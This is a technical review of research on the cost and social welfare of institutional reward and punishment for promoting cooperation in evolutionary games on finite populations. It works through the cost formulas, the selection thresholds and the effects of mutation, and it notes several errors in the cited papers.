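| Incentive | Policy | β = 0 | β = ln 2 | β infinite |
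|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward | 13.5 | 12.54 | 9 |
| 1 | Punishment | 13.5 | 13.5 | 11.25 |
| 2 | Either | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 3 | Reward | 40.5 | 40.5 | 33.75 |
| 3 | Punishment | 40.5 | 37.61 | 27 |

For any β, Duong and Han prove that both costs lie between (N²θ/2)(H + 1/(N − 1)) and N(N − 1)θ(H + 1). With 100 individuals, these bounds are about 25,900θ and 61,200θ, so for a given incentive, the game and the strength of selection can change the cost by a factor of at most 2.4. Population size has a much larger effect, since the cost grows roughly like N² ln N.

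As the population size N grows, the cost divided by (N²θ/2)(ln N + 0.58) tends to 1 + exp(−β|Δ|), where Δ is the limiting payoff difference including the incentive. Duong and Han give this result for the donation game. Their formula for the public goods game can give a limit above 2, which contradicts their own upper bound, but the formula with |Δ| also holds for that game.

### Reward or punishment

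The table suggests a rule that Duong and Han prove for every positive strength of selection. Reward costs less than punishment when θ is below −δ, the same when θ equals −δ, and more when θ is above −δ.

This follows from the formula for the stays. The part of v_j that is the same in every state contributes equally to both costs, so they differ only through the part proportional to u^(j−1). If θ is below −δ, u is less than 1 and the extra stays are mostly in states with few cooperators, where there are few people to reward and many to punish. If θ is above −δ, the extra stays are mostly in states with few defectors.

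The costs of the two policies never differ by much. In a population of 100, the more expensive policy costs at most 19% more than the other. This bound follows from the limits as β goes to infinity.

Since θ = −δ gives a cooperation share of one half, reward is cheaper for targets below 50% and punishment is cheaper for targets above 50%, provided the institution pays the smallest incentive that reaches the target. Duong and Han see this as consistent with earlier findings that rewards are good at establishing cooperation where it is rare and punishments at maintaining it where it is common.

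### When a larger incentive costs less

It seems obvious that the institution should pay the least incentive that meets its target. Under strong selection, this can be a mistake. In the population of three with β = 10, rewarding cooperators has these costs:

| Bonus | Long-run share of cooperation | Expected cost of an episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 12% | 22.7 |
| 2 | 50% | 27.0 |
| 2.07 | 80% | 27.9 |
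| 2.27 | 99.6% | 26.8 |
| 2.5 | 99.995% | 28.3 |

Raising the bonus from 2.07 to 2.27 lowers the total cost and almost eliminates full defection. When the bonus θ is near 2, neither strategy has much of an advantage, so the number of cooperators rises and falls for a long time and the institution makes many payments. At 2.27, each payment is 10% larger, but the population settles sooner, so the institution makes about 13% fewer of them. Once the population settles nearly as fast as it can, raising the bonus further only adds to the cost.

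How strong must selection be for this to happen? Let K be the cost divided by N²θ/2, which depends on θ only through u, and let K′ be its rate of change with ln u. A small increase ε in the bonus raises θ by the fraction ε/θ and, where K is falling, lowers K by the fraction βε × (−K′/K). The total rises as long as the first fraction is larger, which means βθ is less than K/(−K′). Since βθ = ln u − βδ, this is the same as

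−βδ < K/(−K′) − ln u

The right-hand side depends only on u and N. Let F* be its smallest value over all u for which K is falling. If −βδ is no greater than F*, the total cost never falls as the incentive increases. If −βδ is greater, there is a range of incentives where it does. The threshold strength of selection is therefore

β* = F*/(−δ)

For rewards in a population of three, the expression to minimise is

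(u + 1)(5u + 4)(u² + u + 1)/(u(4u² − 2u − 5)) − ln u

Its minimum is F* = 10.93, at u = 4.30. The threshold is 5.46 when b = 2 and 5.75 when b = 1.8, the value of b in Duong and Han's example. The formula and its proof come from the supplement to Duong and Han's preprint, *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations* (2021). The preprint's main text prints the denominator at half its correct size, but the minimum it gives is correct.

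F* falls as the population grows, from 6.65 for N = 4 to 3.15 for N = 50 and about 3.0 for N = 100. Without an incentive, a defector who compares itself with a cooperator copies it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βδ)). At the threshold, this happens in about one in 56,000 comparisons when N = 3 and about one in 21 when N = 100. The effect therefore requires almost deterministic copying in the smallest populations but appears under fairly ordinary selection in larger ones.

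For N = 3, minimising the corresponding expression for punishment gives a threshold of 5.12 instead of 10.93, so with b = 2 the cost of punishment can start to fall at β = 2.56. A larger fine saves more because the population then spends more of its time in states with few defectors, where punishment costs less.

### Finding the cheapest incentive

Duong and Han turn this into a procedure whose inputs are the population size, the strength of selection, the payoffs and the required share of cooperation ω.

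1. Calculate δ and the least sufficient incentive θ_0.
2. Find F* for reward or punishment, and from it β*.
3. If β is at most β*, choose θ_0.
4. If β is above β*, find the incentive θ_2 at which the cost stops falling and starts to rise again. If θ_2 is not above θ_0, choose θ_0. Otherwise, calculate the cost at both and choose the cheaper one.

For step 4, let u_2 be the largest solution of K/(−K′) − ln u = −βδ. Then θ_2 = ln(u_2)/β − δ.

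Their example with three individuals, b = 1.8, c = 1 and β = 10 shows each possible outcome. The cost stops falling at a bonus of 2.16, where it is 25.61.

| Required share | θ_0 | Cost at θ_0 | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.845 | 23.60 | 1.845 |
| 70% | 1.942 | 26.45 | 2.16 |
| 99.9999% | 2.591 | above 25.61 | 2.591 |

An institution that requires 70% cooperation should pay a bonus large enough to get more than 99%, because its expected cost is lower than that of the smallest bonus that gets 70%. If the institution requires only 25%, it should pay the smallest bonus that gets 25%, which has an even lower expected cost.

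Choosing θ_2 reduces the cost modestly. With 100 individuals, b = 2, c = 1 and β = 5, the smallest bonus that achieves 70% cooperation is 1.022, and an episode costs about 53,000. Raising the bonus to about 1.34 meets the target at the lowest cost, 48,900, which is 8% less. Duong and Han observe that when the population is large and β is somewhat above the threshold, θ_2 is the best choice for any target between 1% and 99%.

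The closed cost formula and the existence of the threshold β* hold for every population size. At or below β*, the cost never falls as the incentive increases, and above β* it changes direction at least twice. The procedure also requires that it change direction exactly twice above β*, so that there is only one dip. To establish this, Duong and Han had to count the positive roots of a polynomial of degree 4N − 6. They calculated its coefficients by computer for populations of up to 100 and found two sign changes in each case. By Descartes' rule of signs, the polynomial then has at most two positive roots, and a separate argument shows that it has at least two. They conjecture that the same holds for all N. In a larger population, a second dip could in principle contain a cheaper incentive that the procedure would miss, but we can still check for one by plotting the cost formula.

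### Equal chances for the two kinds of mutant

The formula gives a lone cooperator and a lone defector equal weight. Han and Tran-Thanh introduced this assumption without arguing for it. Duong and colleagues later defended it for cases where mutation is negligible. The formula describes the many simulations that start in either uniform population with equal probability and end when the population is uniform again. Duong and colleagues see it as a guide to budgeting over an intermediate period, long enough for one strategy to take over but too short for the next mutant to appear.

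They also acknowledge that the starts are not equally likely in the long run. A lone cooperator should be weighted by the share of time spent in full defection, 1/(1 + u^(N−1)), and a lone defector by the share spent in full cooperation. Duong and colleagues present this as a problem for frequent mutation, but it also arises when mutation is rare, because these shares are the rare-mutation limit.

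With the long-run weights, the number of stays simplifies. The constant part disappears and only the part proportional to u^(j−1) remains:

cost of an episode with reward = N²θ × ((1 + u)/(1 + u^(N−1))) × Σ u^(j−1)/(N − j)

In the population of three with θ = 1 and β = ln 2, an episode costs 9.64 if it starts with a lone cooperator and 15.43 if it starts with a lone defector. The average cost is 12.54 if the two starts are weighted equally, and 10.8 with the long-run weights of 4/5 for the lone cooperator and 1/5 for the lone defector.

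That difference is small, but it can be much larger in a large population under strong selection. With 100 individuals, infinite β and a bonus too small to make cooperation advantageous, every mutant appears in a population of defectors. The lone cooperator disappears at the first change, so the long-run cost is 101θ. Using equal weights gives 25,900θ, because it amounts to assuming that half of all episodes begin in a population of cooperators, which a lone defector then takes over. If the bonus is large enough to make cooperation advantageous, the long-run cost is 10,000θ, and equal weights give 30,900θ.

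The choice of weights matters because the optimisation problem mixes two time scales. The required share of cooperation is a long-run average over many mutants, but the cost is for a single episode, with starting states weighted differently from how often they occur in the long run. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) still use equal weights in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*. The cost still dips after the correction, at least in the population of three. With β = 10, raising the bonus from 2.07 to 2.27 lowers the long-run cost of an episode from 27.9 to 22.4.

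### One mutant at a time

Duong and Han defend the assumption of rare mutation because they expect no closed formula for the share of cooperation without it. They also cite studies that have found that the approximation holds well beyond the strict limit of very small mutation rates.

Whether the formula works for costs depends on how long an episode lasts. Without selection or further mutation, a population of 100 takes about 1,035 steps on average to become uniform again, and with θ = 1 the episode costs about 51,800. If mutation continues at a rate of 1/201, where the long-run distribution is flat, uniform spells last 201 steps on average but fill only 2/101 of the time. The mixed periods between them must therefore average about 9,950 steps and cost about 497,000 each. The formula underestimates this cost by a factor of almost ten, even though the mutation rate is far below the roughly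 25% found among students playing the prisoner's dilemma.

Strong selection for one strategy shortens the episodes, so a second mutant is less likely to appear before they end. But when an institution faces a new mutant every few hundred steps, a cost calculated for one mutant is a good approximation only if most episodes end sooner than that.

### Knowing the number of cooperators

The institution in these models always knows j. Duong, Durbac and Han (2022), in *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, state this explicitly and justify it on the grounds that the population is well-mixed. That makes j a complete description of the population, but it does not explain how an institution would learn j. They also call the policy of treating all cooperators or all defectors alike rather unsophisticated, and defend it as the usual one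 in the literature.

An institution with this policy must recognise cooperators, and it pays each one the same bonus whatever their number, j. It still needs to know when everyone cooperates, because the formula includes no payments in uniform populations. At that point there is no other strategy to copy, so the institution can suspend the bonus without changing any transition probability, provided it notices the first defector at once and resumes payment before anybody makes a comparison.

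If it cannot do that, it has to keep paying everyone. When mutation is rare, nearly all its spending then occurs while the population is uniform. If the long-run share of cooperation is ω, the average cost per step is close to Nθω for reward and Nθ(1 − ω) for punishment.

The cost of reward now rises whenever the bonus does, because both θ and ω rise. In the population of three with β = 10, increasing the bonus from 2.07 to 2.27 raises the cost per step from about 5.0 to 6.8, so the dip is gone. The choice between reward and punishment still switches at θ = −δ, but the difference in cost between them is much larger. At 90% cooperation, reward costs nine times as much as punishment, because the institution pays everyone a bonus most of the time and would rarely have anyone to fine.

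## 2023 to 2026: conditional incentives, frequent mutation and social welfare

An institution that knows the number of cooperators can reward them while they are few and fine defectors once defectors are few. A reward of θ and a fine of θ change the payoff difference by the same amount, so the population behaves exactly as it would under either policy alone, and only the institution's cost changes. Duong and colleagues analysed this mixed policy in their paper on hybrid incentives, published in final form in 2023.

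### Paying for the cheaper incentive

With j cooperators, the mixed policy costs θ times the smaller of j and N − j per step. A stay in state j lasts N²/(j(N − j)) steps on average, so it costs N²θ/max(j, N − j). If v_j is again the expected number of stays in state j over two episodes, one starting with each kind of mutant, the expected cost of an episode is

E_mix = (N²θ/2) × Σ v_j / max(j, N − j)

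The saving is largest in big populations. Without selection, an episode among 100 individuals costs about 13,800θ under the mixed policy, compared with 51,800θ under reward or punishment alone. The cost of the pure policies grows like N² ln N, but that of the mixed policy grows only like N², because the institution never rewards or punishes more than half the population. In the population of three (b = 2, c = 1, θ = 1, β = ln 2), the mixed policy costs 8.68, reward 12.54 and punishment 13.5.

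The switch comes at a different point if one incentive is more efficient. For example, if raising a cooperator's payoff by one unit costs half as much as lowering a defector's by one, the institution should keep rewarding until two thirds of the population cooperate.

The main theorem extends Duong and Han's result for the pure policies. There is again a critical strength of selection β* above which the cost can dip as θ rises, and a similar algorithm finds the cheapest incentive. For N = 3, the method from the pure policies requires the minimum of

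(1 + u)(1 + u + u²)/(u(u − 1)) − ln u

over u > 1. This is 7.34, at u = 3.72. With b = 2 and c = 1, β* is therefore 3.67, between the thresholds of 2.56 for punishment and 5.46 for reward.

### Stopping the bonus early

In 2024, Duong and colleagues studied an institution that pays each cooperator θ only while there are at most t cooperators. They give two reasons for such a limit. Cooperators may survive without help once they are common, and a budget spread over too many people may not change anyone's behaviour. The first reason doesn't apply to the donation game, where defectors earn more than cooperators however many cooperators there are.

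When mutation is rare, the smallest bonus that achieves a long-run cooperation share of ω is

θ_0 = [ln(ω/(1 − ω))/β − (N − 1)δ]/t

where δ is the payoff difference without incentives. Fewer paid states require a larger bonus. With 100 individuals, b = 2 and c = 1, a share of 50% requires a bonus of 1.02 if the institution pays in all 99 mixed states, and 101 if it pays only a lone cooperator.

For t = 1, the paper proves that the cost always rises with θ, at any population size and strength of selection. The proof inverts the matrix by recursion, but the result also has a short explanation. Let p be the probability that the next change from state 1 is upwards, and q the probability that a population with two cooperators returns to one before everyone cooperates. Let r be the probability that a population with a lone defector ever falls to one cooperator. Then

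E = (N²θ/(2(N − 1))) × (1 + r)/(1 − pq)

The bonus affects only p, because the institution pays nothing in the states that determine q and r. A larger bonus makes each stay in state 1 more expensive and, by raising p, makes further stays more likely. A bonus paid in every state can save money by helping the population reach full cooperation, but this bonus has no effect in states with more than one cooperator.

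Paying a bonus only when there is one cooperator (t = 1) can cost far more than paying in both mixed states. In the population of three, reaching 50% cooperation with t = 1 takes a bonus of 4 and costs 9(1 + exp(2β)), while a bonus of 2 in both mixed states gives the same share for 27 at any β. The t = 1 policy is cheaper for β below 0.35, but it costs 45 at β = ln 2 and about 4.4 billion at β = 10. It costs so much under strong selection because the bonus makes cooperation the better strategy when there is one cooperator, but defection remains better when there are two, so the population goes back and forth between those states.

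For larger t, Duong and colleagues conjecture a critical value t*. Up to t*, the cost would rise with the bonus at every β, and beyond it the cost would dip when selection is strong. The paper gives t* = N − 1 for small populations, but its plots, for populations of up to six, show dips only at t = N − 1, so t* should be N − 2.

Even the corrected value does not minimise the cost in a large population. For example, with 100 individuals, b = 2, c = 1, β = 5 and t = 98, the bonus stops when one defector is left. Raising the bonus from 1.10 to 1.44 lowers the cost of an episode from about 2.0 million to 1.4 million. Once the bonus stops, the last defector has the advantage, and the population falls back about 164 times on average before that defector switches to cooperation. A larger bonus shortens each of these relapses. Paying the bonus in the last state as well makes them rare, and a bonus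 of 1.34 in every mixed state reduces the cost to 48,900.

### Costs when mutation is frequent

The 2024 paper also considers arbitrary mutation rates and uses the same transition probabilities as the model here. It gives the expected cost from state i as the sum of n_ij θ_j over all states from 0 to N, where θ_j is the spending per step in state j and n_ij is an entry of (I − U)⁻¹. But U is the full transition matrix, so I − U has no inverse, as shown earlier for I − P, and the printed formula doesn't define a cost.

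The simulations use six individuals, t = 1 or 5, and β = 1, 5 or 10, with several starting states. Duong and colleagues report that for t = 1 the cost falls as μ rises. For t = 5 it also falls if β is small enough, but it depends on μ in a more complicated way when β is large. They say they count the cost until the population is uniform. Taken literally, this means the cost is zero when there are no cooperators at the start, because the population is already uniform.

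A possible repair comes from the paper's sections on rare mutation, where starting with all defectors means starting with one cooperator, just after the first mutation. If we start there and invert the matrix for states 1 to N − 1 only, the cost is finite and approaches the rare-mutation formula as μ goes to 0. With b = 2, c = 1, β = 1 and a bonus of 1, this reading also reproduces the fall in cost for t = 1, from 12.0 in the rare-mutation limit to 10.7 at μ = 0.1.

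It doesn't reproduce the fall for t = 5. Nor does counting until full cooperation, at least not at every bonus:

| Cost for N = 6, t = 5, β = 1 | Bonus | μ → 0 | μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one cooperator until uniformity | 1 | 37.1 | 64.0 |
| From one cooperator until uniformity | 3 | 267 | 291 |
| From no cooperators until full cooperation | 1 | 756 | 546 |
| From no cooperators until full cooperation | 3 | 335 | 378 |

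The paper's text, its rare-mutation formulas and its results for t = 1 best fit the reading that the process stops once the population is uniform. The curves for t = 5 remain unexplained, and they are weak evidence about the effect of mutation. We should expect a rise in all but the smallest populations. With one cooperator among six, a mutation is five times as likely to add a cooperator as to remove the only one, so mutation prolongs the mixed period.

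With θ = 1 and β = ln 2, the cost until the population of three becomes uniform falls from 12.54 in the limit μ → 0 to 10.79 at μ = 0.1. Mutation raises the chance that the count changes in a given step from 2/9 to 3/10, so the average stay in a mixed state shortens from 4.5 steps to 3.3.

Mutation can still make lasting cooperation more expensive. The count stops when the population reaches either full defection or full cooperation, and at μ = 0.1 the next mutant appears after only ten steps on average. Suppose instead that the institution wants a long-run cooperation share of 80% and pays every cooperator in every step. It needs a bonus of 3 and spends 7.2 per step in the rare-mutation limit, but at μ = 0.1 it needs a bonus of about 5.35 and spends 12.8 per step, and no bonus can raise the share above 84%. Mutation helps only when the target is low. A share of 20% requires a bonus of 1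 when mutation is very rare, but none at μ = 0.1, because random switching alone keeps 26% cooperating.

### Games in which the payoff gap varies

In the donation game, the same bonus can close the payoff gap in every state. Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, considered all games with two players and two strategies, where this need not be true. They also replaced the equal weights for the two kinds of mutant with the long-run weights.

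The smallest sufficient incentive has the same formula, with δ replaced by the average payoff difference over all mixed states. At β = 0 the cost of reward is N²θH for every game, where H = 1 + 1/2 + ⋯ + 1/(N − 1), because payoffs have no influence. As β goes to infinity, the cost tends to N²θ/(N − 1) if the bonus is too small to give cooperators the higher payoff in any state, and to N²θ if it is large enough to do so in every state. For punishment, the two limits are reversed. If both incentives are equally efficient, the cost of the mixed policy tends to N²θ/(N − 1) in both cases, which is about 101θ for 100 individuals.

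Between these limits, Duong and colleagues invert the matrix numerically, because they consider a closed formula intractable. With the long-run weights, however, the product formula for π supplies one. When mutation is rare, the expected number of steps in a mixed state j per mutant is π_j/μ. Let G_0 = 1 and G_j = exp(β × (Δ_1 + ⋯ + Δ_j)), where each Δ includes the incentive. The expected cost of reward is then

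N²θ/(1 + G_(N−1)) × Σ (G_(j−1) + G_j)/(N − j)

with j running from 1 to N − 1. For punishment, the denominator N − j becomes j.

The paper's simulations use ten individuals and three games. In its prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator's disadvantage grows from 1.33 with one cooperator to 2.22 with nine. In its snowdrift game (under the name Hawk and Dove), a lone cooperator earns 0.67 more than the defectors, but nine cooperators earn 1.11 less than the last defector. The stag hunt is a coordination game in which the reverse holds: a lone cooperator earns 1.11 less, while nine cooperators earn 0.67 more. For β = 10, the formula gives these costs of reward:

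| Bonus | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 210 million | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 5.9 million | 50 |
| 1.2 | 22 | 196 | 120 |
| 1.8 | 4.8 million | 180 | 180 |
| 2.4 | 303 | 240 | 240 |

The enormous costs arise in coexistence games, where selection keeps the population at a mixture of cooperators and defectors and the institution keeps paying. The snowdrift game is a coexistence game even without a bonus, and any bonus between 1.33 and 2.22 turns the prisoner's dilemma into one. The smallest bonus that achieves 50% cooperation, 1.78, lies in the middle of that range, so paying only what the target requires is close to the most expensive choice.

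Duong and colleagues report that the cost of reward rises steadily in the snowdrift game, and that it peaks and then falls sharply in the stag hunt. The payoffs they state give the opposite result, so the two descriptions seem to be swapped. Their finding for the prisoner's dilemma, that the cost rises, falls and rises again, agrees with the formula.

They also simulated the collective risk game, a common model of climate action. Players in groups of five each decide whether to give up a tenth of their endowment. If fewer than two contribute, there is a probability r that everyone in the group loses what they have left. The cost curve again dips under strong selection, and the dip is sharper at higher r.

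The likely reason is that a contribution helps its giver only when exactly one of the four others contributes. In a large population, the probability of this is at most 42%, so contributing gains at most 0.42r of the endowment and costs 0.1 of it. At r = 0.01, the gain never covers the cost. At r = 0.9, it does over a wide middle range of cooperator counts but not when nearly everyone contributes, which again keeps the population mixed.

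### Counting everyone's payoff

Minimising the institution's spending is a narrow aim because it ignores the players' payoffs. Bonuses and fines both cost the institution money, but a bonus raises the payoff of the cooperator who receives it, while a fine lowers the payoff of the player who pays it. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, therefore judge incentives by social welfare, the total payoff of the population minus the institution's spending. They average it over the stationary distribution, which allows for mutation and avoids choosing a stopping point.

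Let a be the efficiency of the incentive, meaning that each unit of spending changes a payoff by a units. Changing one payoff by θ then costs θ/a. In the donation game, welfare in a step with j cooperators is

reward: j × (b − c + θ − θ/a)

punishment: j × (b − c) − (N − j) × (θ + θ/a)

For 50 individuals with b = 2, c = 1, β = 0.1 and μ = 0.001, Han and colleagues found that reward and punishment of equal strength produced the same level of cooperation, but reward gave positive welfare over a much wider range. Punishment did so only at efficiencies above 2. With reward, welfare kept rising with the bonus at an efficiency of 3, levelled off at an efficiency of 1, and peaked at a bonus of about 1.2 when efficiency was 0.7. With punishment at an efficiency of 3, welfare peaked at a fine of about 1.6. Han and colleagues report cooperation of roughly 50% and 80% at these two peaks. The stationary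 distribution for the stated parameters gives about 65% and 90%, so welfare still peaks short of full cooperation.

The mutation rate can determine whether any bonus is worthwhile. In the population of three with β = ln 2 and an efficiency of 0.7, the best bonus in the rare-mutation limit is about 1.3, which raises welfare from 0.18 to 0.37 per step. At a mutation rate of μ = 0.1, the best bonus is zero, because random switching already produces enough cooperation for a welfare of 0.79 per step, and a bonus would cost more than the extra cooperation is worth.

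Han and colleagues also studied incentives that individuals give each other. They added a third strategy, whose players cooperate and give up 1 unit of payoff either to punish each defector they meet or to reward each cooperator. Across the mutation rates they tried, punishment usually produced more cooperation and reward produced more welfare. Peer punishment looked worse as mutation increased. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, report the same ranking when both peer strategies are available at once.

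### Reward efficiency below, at and above 1

In their paper on welfare under institutional incentives, Nguyen and colleagues turned these comparisons into theorems for rare mutation. They let θ stand for the spending on each cooperator, who receives aθ. They also add up welfare over one episode, from a single mutant until the population is uniform, instead of averaging it per step. For reward in the donation game,

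welfare of an episode = (b − c + (a − 1)θ) × M

where M is the number of cooperators summed over all steps of the episode, on average.

At a = 1 the first factor is constant, so welfare is proportional to M. By the theorem, it rises to a single peak and then falls. In the population of three, the peak comes at a long-run cooperation share of 66%, whatever the strength of selection. Welfare falls beyond the peak because a larger bonus brings the population to full cooperation sooner, and the count stops just as the population reaches this state, which has the highest welfare. The fall doesn't mean that more cooperation does harm. Average welfare per step is a better guide for an institution concerned with the long run, and at a = 1 it levels off instead of falling, as Han and colleagues found.

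For a > 1, each unit spent creates more than one unit of payoff. If selection is weaker than a critical strength, welfare never falls as the bonus increases past the point where M peaks. If selection is stronger, welfare rises, falls and rises again as the bonus increases. The critical strength is 1.37 in the population of three with a = 1.2. In both cases, welfare eventually grows without limit, so the model has no best bonus unless we add a budget or let efficiency decline.

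For a < 1, the result depends on a second threshold:

a* = (c(N − 1) + b)/(Nb)

The threshold a* is about c/b in a large population, and 0.505 for 100 individuals with b = 2 and c = 1. Below a*, a bonus large enough to make cooperation as profitable as defection wastes more than cooperation creates, so welfare is already negative at that bonus. Between a* and 1, welfare falls steadily after M peaks. Below a*, welfare also falls after M peaks if selection is weak enough, although the theorem's statement has "non-decreasing" where its proof gives "non-increasing". If selection is stronger, welfare falls, rises for a while and falls again.

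Another theorem shows that, for a < 1, the best bonus is either zero or close to −δ/a, the spending that makes the two strategies equally profitable. In the second case, its distance from −δ/a shrinks at least as fast as 1/(aβ). With 100 individuals, b = 2, c = 1 and a = 0.8, the best bonus is zero under weak selection. As selection strengthens, it jumps at a critical β and then settles near 1.28.

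The last theorem compares a reward and a fine that change payoffs by the same amount. If both are equally efficient, reward gives at least as much welfare as punishment at every strength of incentive, provided that

a ≥ (N − 2)/(N + 2(N − 1)H)

For 100 individuals the right-hand side is 0.087, so reward gives higher social welfare than punishment even if cooperators receive only 9% of what the institution spends. If they receive at least 54%, reward is better no matter how efficient punishment is. Duong and Han had found punishment cheaper for any cooperation target above one half. The ranking changes because they counted a bonus as money lost and ignored the harm done by a fine.
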